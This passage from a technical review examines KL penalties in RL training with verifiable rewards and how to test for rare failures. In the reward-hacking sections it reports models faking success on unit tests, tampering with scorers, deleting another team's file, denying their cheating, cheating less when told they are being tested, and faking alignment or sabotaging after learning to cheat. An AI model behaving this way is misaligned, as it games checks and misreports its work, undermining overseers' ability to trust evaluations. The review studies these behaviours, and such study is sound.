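Three settings are also too few to support the paper's claim of statistical significance at the 5% level. Three numbers can fall in six orders, so a perfectly increasing one has a one-in-six chance of arising at random. The paper gives a single total for each setting, with no range across repeated runs. It also derives a recommended KL weight of 1.082 from a curve with three adjustable constants fitted to the three totals. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that such a curve fits exactly whatever the data.

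The measure is unstable. At the loosest setting, the gap fell as low as −3 million, which can happen when the formula divides by a starting value near zero. If the model got no answers right in the first batch, the formula would divide later accuracy by a safety constant of about 0.0000001, turning an accuracy of 36% into roughly 3 million. A large negative gap means that the true reward rose much more than the proxy, relative to their starting values, which is the opposite of reward hacking. The total excludes negative gaps, so they don't count in the loosest setting's favor.

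The evidence for the explanation is also weak. Entropy, which measures how varied the model's output is, was between 0.81 and 0.82 at all three settings after the first stage. The strictest version's output became slightly more varied during the second stage, and its responses were closer to the reward models' training data than the loosest version's were. Disagreement rose with strictness, from 1.80 to 2.09, but the paper does not show that a lack of variety caused the increase.

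The paper's theory doesn't support the explanation either. Its proposition states that entropy never rises as the KL weight increases, but its proof sketch and appendix derive that entropy never falls. The appendix also omits a term for the reference policy's probabilities, and with that term included, entropy can move in either direction. If the reference policy is uniform, for instance, entropy rises with the KL weight, because a very strict penalty keeps every response equally likely, while a very loose one lets the policy concentrate on the highest-scoring response.

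A strict first stage could still make a later stage more dangerous, and this is worth testing again. A better experiment would vary only the KL weight in the first stage, use the same penalty for every version in the second stage, and report plain accuracy over several runs.

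## Evidence from language-model training without a KL penalty

For some tasks, a program can score a model's answers without a learned judge. It can compare a mathematics answer with the known correct one, or run code against unit tests, which check that the code gives the right output for chosen inputs. Researchers call training on such scores reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Since early 2025, several developers have trained reasoning models this way without a KL penalty.

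### How the training works

Many recipes build on a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which handles each question in four steps:

1. The current model writes a group of responses, for example 16.
2. A program scores each response, for example 1 if the answer is right and −1 if it is wrong.
3. The method subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the response's advantage.
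4. Training makes the tokens (words or parts of words) of responses with a positive advantage more likely, and those of the others less likely.

If four of the 16 answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58.

Standard GRPO restrains the model in two ways. Clipping removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set factor, often 1.2, in one round of sampling and training. The KL penalty, with weight β (1/η in the earlier notation), discourages the model from moving away from a fixed reference policy, usually the model as it was before this training. Clipping slows the model's change but doesn't limit how far it can go. At a factor of 1.28 per round, a token's probability could rise from 1% to 50% in about 16 rounds. Developers who drop the KL penalty usually keep clipping, so their training still restrains how fast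 the model changes.

### Why some developers dropped the penalty

*DAPO* (2025), a report from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, describes an openly published system for training a 32-billion-parameter model on mathematics. It leaves out the KL term as unnecessary, on the grounds that a model learning to write long chains of reasoning can move far from its starting point anyway. Mistral's 2025 report on its Magistral reasoning model adds that the policy diverges substantially even with the penalty, so computing it doesn't justify running a second copy of the model.

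Long reasoning makes the KL penalty large because divergence adds up over the tokens of a response. If the new policy diverges from the reference by an average of 0.01 per token, a 10,000-token response has a total divergence of 100. At β = 0.1 the penalty is 10, far more than the most reward a right answer can receive. At β = 0.001 it is 0.1. This suggests that a strong penalty hinders training, but it doesn't show whether the penalty was protecting anything.

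In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that a KL penalty helps with a learned judge because it keeps the system near the responses that the judge learned from and can score accurately. A program that compares answers is just as accurate on strange responses as on familiar ones, so staying near the reference model does not make its scores more reliable. Liu and colleagues add that removing the penalty saves memory and computation and may improve results.

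This differs from the theorems on greedy choice under a KL penalty, which need the penalty to keep estimation errors small. Here there is no estimate, so the penalty isn't needed for that purpose. But developers also use a KL penalty to keep training stable and to preserve abilities or habits that the score doesn't measure, and the argument doesn't cover those uses.

### What the published results compare

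DAPO raised accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for school students, from 30% with plain GRPO to 50%. The report lists the gains as it added each technique:

| System | Accuracy on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30% |
| + ignoring responses cut off for length | 36% |
| + a looser upper clipping limit | 38% |
| + a gradual penalty for excessive length | 41% |
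| + equal weight for every token | 42% |
| + skipping questions with all answers right or all wrong | 50% |

None of these changes is the removal of the KL penalty, so they don't isolate its effect. DeepSeek's comparable system scored 47% after twice as many training steps, but the two recipes differ in too many ways for that comparison to isolate the effect either.

Liu and colleagues set β to zero throughout. Their 7-billion-parameter model reached 43.3% on the same examination after 27 hours of training on eight graphics processors. This is good evidence that a model can learn competition mathematics without the penalty, but it doesn't show what the same run would have scored with it.

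Even the size of the improvement is hard to interpret. Liu and colleagues tested one base model, before any reinforcement learning, on five mathematics benchmarks with different prompt formats. It averaged 38.2% with the question alone, 26.5% with its usual format and 0.0% with the format DeepSeek had used. A training run that started with DeepSeek's format could gain a great deal just by recovering ability the format had suppressed.

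Smaller studies did vary the penalty. *Few-Shot Vision-Language Reasoning for Satellite Imagery via Verifiable Rewards* (2025) compared two weights on questions about satellite images:

| Task | β = 0.001 | β = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying images | 56.3 | 53.9 |
| Answering questions about images | 65.8 | 63.6 |
| Locating objects | 31.4 | 30.7 |
| Knowledge | 57.2 | 57.8 |

The lighter penalty did slightly better on three of the four tasks. With the heavier penalty, the model wrote long and often nonsensical responses for about 200 steps, so the heavier penalty didn't stabilise training here. However, both settings include some penalty, and differences of one or two points could easily come from chance.

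*Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) comes closer to the comparison a developer needs. Its main method trains a "senior" model by having it write responses together with a frozen "junior", the same model before reinforcement learning. The aim is to keep the senior's reasoning usable by the junior. As an ablation, the study replaced this arrangement with an ordinary KL penalty towards the junior. In this test, a light penalty (β = 0.001) was redundant. The senior kept its problem-solving ability, but its text was no easier for the junior to predict, and handoffs between the two went no better than under GRPO. At β = 0.1, the text became more predictable, but accuracy fell by more than five percentage points and handoffs got worse.

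The result can reverse when the score is less exact. *UniGRPO* (2026) trained an image generator, and no program can check the quality of an image the way it can check a sum. Without a penalty, the reward on held-out prompts rose and then fell, and the images developed unnatural, oversaturated textures. A penalty on changes to the model's velocity field, which guides it from noise to an image, kept training stable and the textures realistic.

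### Recipes that keep the penalty

Dropping the KL term is common but far from universal. *UloRL* (2025), a recipe for very long outputs, follows DAPO and removes it. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), which trained a range of open models on the DeepSeek recipe, keeps it. So does *Single-Rollout Hidden-State Dynamics for Training-Free RLVR Data Selection* (2026), which gives preventing "excessive policy drift" as the reason, even though a program checks its answers. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey, lists a KL penalty in the recipe for the Kimi models, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and in a method called REINFORCE++. (It also prints one in DAPO's objective, which is a mistake.)

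NVIDIA's ProRL, also from 2025, keeps the KL penalty but periodically replaces the reference policy with a recent copy of the model in training. Without these resets, the penalty would come to dominate the loss as the model moved away from the reference, and learning would stall. NVIDIA started from a model that could already reason coherently, so its reference policy had more worth preserving than a raw base model would have.

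If the reference is reset during training, the penalty still prevents sudden jumps, but it no longer ties the final model to the behaviour that the designer originally trusted. If each period between resets allows a response to become at most ten times as likely, then after five periods it could be 100,000 times as likely as it was at the start. A designer who wants a guarantee like those for quantilizers would need to keep the original reference.

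### Staying close without a penalty

A model trained on its own responses may stay fairly close to where it started even without a KL penalty. Suppose the starting model answers a question correctly in English 9% of the time, correctly in a mixture of languages 1% of the time, and wrongly otherwise. Of the policies that are always right, the one with the lowest KL divergence from the starting model keeps the correct answers in their original proportions, so it uses English 90% of the time. Its divergence is log 10, or 2.3. A policy that always gives the correct mixed-language answer would score just as well, but its divergence would be 4.6. A policy that always copies a textbook solution the starting model would have written one time in a million would have a divergence of 13.8.

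Training on the model's own samples tends towards the first of these policies, because it can only reinforce what the model already produces. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal made this case in *RL's Razor* (2025). They compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to copy supplied answers. Models trained with reinforcement learning forgot less of what they could do before, at the same performance on the new task. Forgetting increased with the KL divergence from the starting model.

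If that tendency is strong enough, an explicit penalty is partly redundant for preserving old abilities. But the tendency is relative to supervised fine-tuning, and DAPO dropped the penalty because reasoning models do move a long way from the initial model. Also, if the check is flawed, the closest policy that passes it may still be a bad one.

### What the program checks

Designers care about more than the result a program checks. DAPO's training data offers a harmless example. DAPO converts answers to integers to make them easy to check. If the answer to a problem has the form (a + √b)/c, the converted problem asks for a + b + c. The right answer (3 + √5)/2 then becomes 10, but so does the wrong answer (2 + √5)/3, so the checker can reward a mistake even though it checks the integer exactly.

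Unit tests leave much more room for reward hacking. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) quotes the reasoning of OpenAI models during training. In one excerpt, a model's code keeps timing out. The model works out that the tests check only the returned value, and it decides to report success without doing the work.

Whether a KL penalty protects against cheating depends on how often the starting model cheats compared with how often it succeeds honestly. The best policy under the penalty multiplies the probability of every response with the same score by the same factor. If an honest solution and a cheat both pass, the ratio of their probabilities therefore stays the same as in the starting model, whatever the value of β.

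Suppose a starting model facing a hard problem solves it honestly 0.1% of the time, passes by cheating 1% of the time, and otherwise fails. A policy that always passes and keeps the same ratio of cheating to honest solutions cheats 91% of the time. To hold cheating to 2%, the penalty coefficient β would have to be about 1.4. A penalty that strict would also prevent the model from learning to solve the problem, since honest solutions would rise only to 0.2%.

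The same rule helps on an easier problem, where the model solves it honestly 10% of the time and cheats once in a million attempts, because it keeps the ratio at one cheat for every 100,000 honest solutions. Without a penalty, a policy that always cheats would score the same as one that never does, and only the tendency to reinforce common responses would favour honesty. The rule protects less if cheating scores higher. If an honest solution passes 90% of the tests and a cheat passes all of them, the ratio shifts towards cheating by a factor of 2.7 at β = 0.1, and by a factor of e¹⁰⁰ at β = 0.001, a typical value in these recipes.

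Other restraints have the same problem if they use only the checker's output. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) tested gradient regularisation, a different penalty on training, and analysed a single run under two assumptions about which accepted responses were correct and which were hacks. Under one assumption, the penalty suppressed hacks and spared correct answers for a period, but under the other it never did both at once. Because the checker's verdicts were identical under both assumptions, adjusting the penalty's strength only changed which assumption it suited. A developer needs information from outside the checker to do better.

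### Reward hacking in large-scale training

Models learned to cheat more readily in some controlled experiments than in others. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* placed models in four games with built-in loopholes and found that the models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* used about 750 coding problems and 26 kinds of exploit, and found it harder than expected to produce reward hacking through reinforcement learning. The researchers suspect that the Qwen 3 models they used don't transfer cheating from one problem to another. In their supervised fine-tuning tests, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models transferred it much more readily. A training recipe that looks safe on one family of models may therefore not be safe on another.

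Cheating to pass a check is visible in principle. Training can also cause a subtler problem if it teaches a model to aim for whatever the grader rewards. Such a model behaves exactly like a well-intentioned one as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI found a way to tell the two apart. They fine-tuned two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. One set stated that the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other stated the reverse. A model that follows the developer's wishes should become more honest with the first set, while one that follows the grader should become more honest with the second.

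The test used early and late versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, from a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. The model has promised a supervisor to be honest and can complete a coding task only by breaking that promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards completion | Broke it when the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
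| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78. Across 14 coding evaluations, the influence of the grader's supposed taste in code style also tended to rise during training, although the strength of the trend varied. When the documents set users against developers and didn't mention a grader, the influence changed little or not at all. In a separate test, training a GPT-OSS model to cheat raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 points.

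Højmark and colleagues compare stages of one run, so their results don't show whether a KL penalty would have slowed the change. The results do show that training can change what a model responds to without the change appearing in a benchmark score. For example, the late version of o3 would look honest in any test where it believed that graders reward honesty.

MacDiarmid and colleagues found wider effects in 2025 work at Anthropic, which Højmark and colleagues cite. After a model learned to cheat in coding environments like those Anthropic uses for its own training, it also cooperated with malicious users in tests, faked agreement with its training goals and attempted sabotage as a coding agent. Safety training on ordinary chat prompts produced good behaviour in chat-like tests, but the misbehaviour persisted in agentic tasks.

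Three remedies worked: preventing the cheating, making the safety training more varied, and telling the model during training that the cheating was acceptable. The last left the cheating in place but stopped it from spreading to other behaviour. None of the three depends on keeping the model close to a reference policy. A KL penalty measured on coding prompts wouldn't directly constrain the model's behaviour in a different setting, and a higher AIME score wouldn't reveal that behaviour.

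### How often current models cheat

In early December 2026, news outlets reported large differences between developers in how often their agents cheat, based on the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan. The tracker's reward-hacking benchmark covers 20 models and reports the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) says that the scenarios span 11 environments and that cheating includes finding shortcuts, tampering with the scorer and crossing boundaries. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space deleted a file that another team was still using. The table adds figures from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

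| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The low figures at the top of the ranking show that large-scale reinforcement learning doesn't inevitably lead to frequent cheating. But these are finished products, and each developer combines many training methods and safeguards, so we can't tell from the ranking whether a KL penalty contributed to any of the differences.

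Reward-hacking rates are quite different in other tests. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, which gives agents multi-step tasks with natural opportunities for shortcuts, found rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for a DeepSeek model. Rates are much higher on cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the UK's AI Security Institute caught all five leading models it tested cheating, and that most didn't admit it when asked.

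In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) audited 1,518 attempts by 22 models at 23 such tasks. With ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the time but solved only 26.1% of the tasks without cheating, so more than a third of the passes came from cheating. This matters for the training recipes too, because developers judge them by benchmark scores. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, points out that loopholes can make an evaluation measure something other than what its designers intended, and that they penalise models that don't exploit them.

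In that study, the strictest prompt, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant failure, cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. But four models cheated more under some of the stricter prompts.

An agent's surroundings also affect how often it cheats. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents built on six leading models. When agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. In networks of 256 agents, the rate was 44% for those with a cheating neighbour and 2% for the rest. A single cheating rate for a model is therefore a poor guide to how it will behave in a team, even though its training is the same.

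Models may also behave differently when they know they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice reports a quick and tentative check on one environment designed to tempt agents into cheating. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. Adding a line that said the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour lowered the rate to 7%, so a test disclosed in this way would have missed about four-fifths of the model's cheating in that environment. The same line made little difference to the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. On a broader set of such environments, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%, although the two are level on Gray Swan's benchmark.

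## What experiments can show about rare harm

A short test is enough to detect cheating that happens in a third of runs, but it will almost certainly miss a failure that happens once in 20,000. Removing a penalty in an ablation can therefore leave average return unchanged, or even raise it, although the penalty was preventing rare failures.

Suppose each run fails independently with probability p. The chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is 5% when p is about 3/n. After n runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. So 300 clean runs are still consistent with a failure rate of 1%. Drug-safety specialists use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains.

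Benchmark scores can rest on far fewer runs. In *Conservative Offline Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Jayaraman and Bastani (2021) scored their method on standard robot logs with ten test episodes for each of five training runs. If one policy completes ten episodes without failure, we can say with 95% confidence only that its failure rate is below about 26%. Pooling 50 failure-free episodes would lower that bound to about 6%, but the five training runs produce five different policies, and one might be much worse than the rest.

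### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose an episode normally earns a return of 1, a penalty lowers this by 0.05, and a failure costs as much as 1,000 episodes earn. Keeping the penalty pays if

1,000 × (reduction in failure rate) > 0.05,

which means that it must cut the failure rate by more than 1 in 20,000. A penalty can't prevent more failures than would occur without it, so the designer only needs to test the version without the penalty. Excluding a failure rate of 1 in 20,000 with 95% confidence takes about 60,000 clean episodes, or 42 days of continuous testing at one minute each. If one failure occurs along the way, the requirement rises to about 95,000. An ablation with 300 episodes would measure the penalty's cost accurately but would have only a 1.5% chance of including a failure at that rate.

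The answer changes greatly with the cost of a failure:

| Cost of a failure, in episodes' return | Smallest reduction in failure rate that justifies the penalty | Clean episodes needed to exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 200 | 600 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 60,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 2 million | 6 million |

When a failure cancels out only 10 episodes' return, an ordinary simulator can show in an afternoon whether failures are rare enough to accept. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) consider a carmaker for which one accident outweighs the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving. By the rule of three, the carmaker would need about 300 million miles without an accident to show, with 95% confidence, that accidents happen less than once per 100 million miles.

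These figures are for 95% confidence, which is stricter than a designer needs if only average return matters. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, argue that decisions should use the posterior mean of the failure rate instead of an upper bound. If the designer initially treats all failure rates as equally likely, the posterior mean after n clean episodes is 1/(n + 2). About 20,000 clean episodes, a third of the number above, would then justify removing the penalty in the main example.

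The prior matters a lot when no failures have been observed. In an example from Winkler and colleagues, an established contrast agent for X-rays causes a serious reaction in 0.15% of patients, and a new one has caused none in 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% for the new agent. Their prior, which has a mean of 0.15% and carries the same weight as data from 28 patients, gives a posterior mean of 0.022%. A prior with the same mean but the weight of 667 patients would give 0.12%.

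Treating upper bounds as estimates can also make a safeguard look harmful. Suppose a designer runs 60,000 episodes without the penalty and 3,000 with it, and sees no failures in either set. The upper bounds on the failure rate are 1 in 20,000 without the penalty and 1 in 1,000 with it. A designer who read these as estimates would conclude that the penalty makes failures 20 times as common, when the bounds differ only because of the amount of testing.

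### Searching for failures

Uesato and colleagues showed that random testing can be a poor way to find rare failures. They trained a simulated humanoid for about 300,000 episodes to stand without falling, and the final version fell once in 110,000 episodes. To have a 95% chance of seeing even one fall, a tester would have to run more episodes than the training used. They also used random testing to look for the most reliable of 50 versions of the agent, but 36 versions never failed, so the test could not rank those 36.

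Their remedy was to choose the starting conditions deliberately:

1. Record which starting positions led to falls earlier in training, when the agent fell more often, and train a network to predict falls from them.
2. Test the final agent mostly from positions that the network rates as risky.
3. Weight each fall to correct for this choice. If the test uses a position ten times as often as it would naturally occur, a fall from it counts as a tenth of a fall.

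This method took a median of 33 episodes to find a fall, compared with 110,000 for random testing. It needed 15,000 episodes instead of 510,000 to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three.

The method requires control over the starting conditions, and it works poorly if the final agent fails in ways that earlier versions didn't. This is a particular concern in an ablation, because removing a penalty may introduce a new kind of failure. The designer should therefore train the predictor on earlier versions of the agent that also lack the penalty.

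### Measuring more than the average

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average return in the worst fraction α of cases. Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, define it as

CVaR_α(X) = E[X | X ≤ the α-quantile of X].

For 100 episodes and α = 0.1, the conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average of the ten lowest returns. Chan and colleagues recommend calculating it across repeated episodes of a trained policy and, separately, across training runs. They found that the algorithms with the best median performance were not always the most reliable.

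Ma and colleagues, for example, tested their method on a simulated four-legged robot that had to reach a goal quickly. Crossing a danger zone on the way carried a small chance of a large penalty. They trained two versions, both pessimistic about unfamiliar actions, one to maximise mean return and the other to maximise CVaR.

| Objective | Mean return | CVaR, worst 10% | Steps in the danger zone |
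|---|---|---|---|
| Mean return | −432.7 | −847.1 | 936 |
| CVaR | −456.0 | −686.6 | 348 |

Risk aversion lowered the mean by about 5% but cut the time spent in the danger zone by 63%, a benefit that isn't visible in the mean. In a simpler navigation task, the version that maximised CVaR also had the better mean, so the trade-off isn't universal. On standard robot tasks with random damage added, mean and CVaR were highly correlated, and optimising for CVaR improved CVaR on only about half of the logs. Ma and colleagues suggest that estimates of CVaR are noisier, which makes training less stable.

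CVaR gives rare failures more weight, but it can't account for failures that never occur in the test. In the break-even example, suppose the penalty prevents every failure and the failure rate without it is exactly 1 in 20,000. Both versions then have a mean return of 0.95, but their true CVaRs for the worst 10% are 0.95 with the penalty and 0.50 without it. But a test of 100 episodes would show no failures 99.5% of the time, and the version without the penalty would then appear better on both measures.

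The rule of three covers only the test conditions, so results under shifted conditions also matter. The total variation distance between two sets of conditions is the most that any event's probability can differ between them. If deployment differs from the test by a distance of 0.01, the failure rate can be up to one percentage point higher, which is 200 times the threshold of 1 in 20,000. *C-GRPO* (2026) uses the same inequality to bound how far a guarantee for language-model training can weaken. An ablation confined to familiar situations also leaves out the cases where an uncertainty penalty is most likely to help.

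An ablation should also try several penalty strengths. When Ma and colleagues removed their penalty entirely, scores on three logs fell from 94 to 12, from 112 to 26 and from 111 to 6. Those tasks need some protection, but comparing two settings can't show whether half the penalty would have been enough. And a penalty that reduces the score may be harmless at a lower strength.

The remaining check is whether the penalty ever changed the chosen action. If it never did during the test, equal returns are no evidence about states where it would. This check can be safer than a full ablation when the penalty acts at the moment of choice, because the designer leaves the penalty on and records what the system would have chosen without it. Both versions behave identically until their choices first differ, so their failure rates can differ by at most the share of episodes in which that happens. If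 the choices never differ in 60,000 episodes, the designer can exclude a benefit as large as one fewer failure per 20,000 episodes. The method doesn't carry over directly to penalties used only in training, because removing one produces a different network whose actions may differ slightly almost everywhere.

### Choosing the strength without trials

How much a penalty appears to help also depends on how well the designer chose its strength. Researchers usually train policies with several strengths and keep the strength that works best in the real environment, or in the simulator for benchmarks, although offline RL is meant to avoid such trials. Ma and colleagues chose their penalty this way and list this as a limitation.

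Kurenkov and Kolesnikov (2022), in *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work*, asked how the ranking of methods depends on the number of policies a designer may try. Given the scores of all N trained policies, in increasing order V₁ to V_N, the expected best score among B policies picked at random is

Σ Vᵢ · [(i/N)ᴮ − ((i − 1)/N)ᴮ].

If three policies score 10, 50 and 90, for example, one trial gives 50 on average and two give about 68. They applied the formula to published results for the simulated hopper:

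| Method | 1 policy tried | 3 policies | 8 policies | 30 policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 1,794 | 2,179 | – | – |
| CQL, which lowers the values of unfamiliar actions | 1,773 | 2,072 | 2,391 | 2,832 |
| MOPO, which penalises model uncertainty | 11 | 24 | 46 | 78 |

Only three versions of imitation were available. Imitation, the most conservative choice, did better than CQL for a designer who could try at most four policies, but a paper that reported only the best scores would make CQL look far better. The same pattern appeared in several other tasks, including finance and energy management.

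Kurenkov and Kolesnikov acknowledge that their measure is of limited use where risk matters, because it considers only the best policy found. Trying the others may cause harm. Testing 30 policies for 100 episodes each takes 3,000 episodes in the real environment, including some under the worst policies.

In *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025) counted single episodes instead of policies because one episode gives only a noisy measure of a policy. They simulated a designer choosing which of eight trained policies to test next. No method was best on all nine logs. Three conservative methods that learn a model of the environment never ranked above sixth out of ten outside the locomotion tasks their developers originally tuned them for.

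More testing sometimes led to a worse choice. On one hopper log, some policies had a lower average return than the best ones but a higher maximum, and over the first few test episodes a designer became more likely to pick one of them. *Latent Representation Alignment for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has since used this kind of evaluation, with budgets of up to 200 episodes. Even if one policy were tested in all 200 episodes and never failed, its failure rate could still be 1.5%.

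### Penalties that set their own strength

Some recent methods try to avoid tuning by calibrating caution against held-out data, so that it shrinks where uncertainty is low. Many use conformal prediction, which turns past errors into a limit on the next one. The designer sets aside n examples, calculates the model's error on each, sorts the errors from smallest to largest, and takes the one at position (1 − δ)(n + 1), rounded up. With 99 examples and δ = 0.1, this is the 90th smallest error. The next error has at least a 90% chance of being no larger than this, whatever the distribution of errors. The guarantee assumes only that the old and new examples are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information.

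*UNIQ* (Upadhyay, 2026) applies this to offline RL. The method trains several value networks, measures their disagreement in each state, and divides it by a conformal bound on the networks' errors in held-out logged steps. Where this ratio is low, the method aims for the better outcomes among the logged actions, and where it is high, it aims lower. It can also subtract κ times the disagreement from the estimated value of the next state.

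On nine robot logs, UNIQ averaged 85.2, compared with 81.6 for IQL, the method it builds on, and 92.9 for the best method in the comparison. The ablations give little support to the extra penalty or the calibration. They cover four logs, with one training run for each setting:

| Setting | Hopper, medium-replay | Average of four logs |
|---|---|---|
| κ = 0 | 58.1 | 57.7 |
| κ = 0.5 | 47.5 | 54.5 |
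| κ = 1 | 13.7 | 48.0 |
| κ = 1, no calibration | 16.1 | 45.2 |
| κ = 2 | 16.7 | 45.3 |

If every task has to use the same κ, setting it to 0 (no penalty) is best on average, although κ = 1 was best on one of the hopper logs. On the hopper's medium-replay log, the calibrated method scored 59.3 at κ = 0 but only 13.7 at κ = 1, and the uncalibrated version scored 16.1 at κ = 1. Upadhyay argues that calibration is critical by comparing the 59.3 with the 16.1, but those scores came from runs with different values of κ. On the other three logs, the calibrated version scored between one and seven points higher, but two runs with apparently identical settings differed by eight points on one of them.

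The tuning problem also remains. Upadhyay reports choosing κ for each task from held-out data, but also writes in the appendix that those choices were based on the sweep, whose scores come from the simulator.

UNIQ's guarantee is also narrower than "calibrated" suggests, because it covers only prediction errors on steps from the log. The method's caution depends on disagreement between networks, and the proof gives no inequality connecting that disagreement to the errors. Upadhyay describes the calibration as a global rescaling, not a guarantee for each state. As with any ensemble, disagreement also can't reveal a mistake that all the networks share.

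Even a valid conformal guarantee holds only on average over states. If dangerous states make up 1% of the log, a 90% guarantee can hold while the limit is wrong in every one of them. Lowering the allowed error rate δ to 1 in 20,000 would require at least 19,999 held-out examples that are exchangeable with the cases the system encounters in use.

A new policy breaks exchangeability because it visits different states from the policy that produced the log. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon* (2025) approximately restores it by reweighting the held-out data to better match what the new policy would do. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) starts from a policy that the designer already knows is safe, and notes that the quantities needed to correct for such shifts are hard to evaluate when there are many variables.

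Its guarantee limits risk on average, but *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) argues that a particular deployment can still exceed the limit. For example, a procedure might have a 90% chance of producing a policy that never fails and a 10% chance of producing one that fails 10% of the time. The average failure rate would be 1%, but a hospital that received the bad policy would have a failure rate of 10%.
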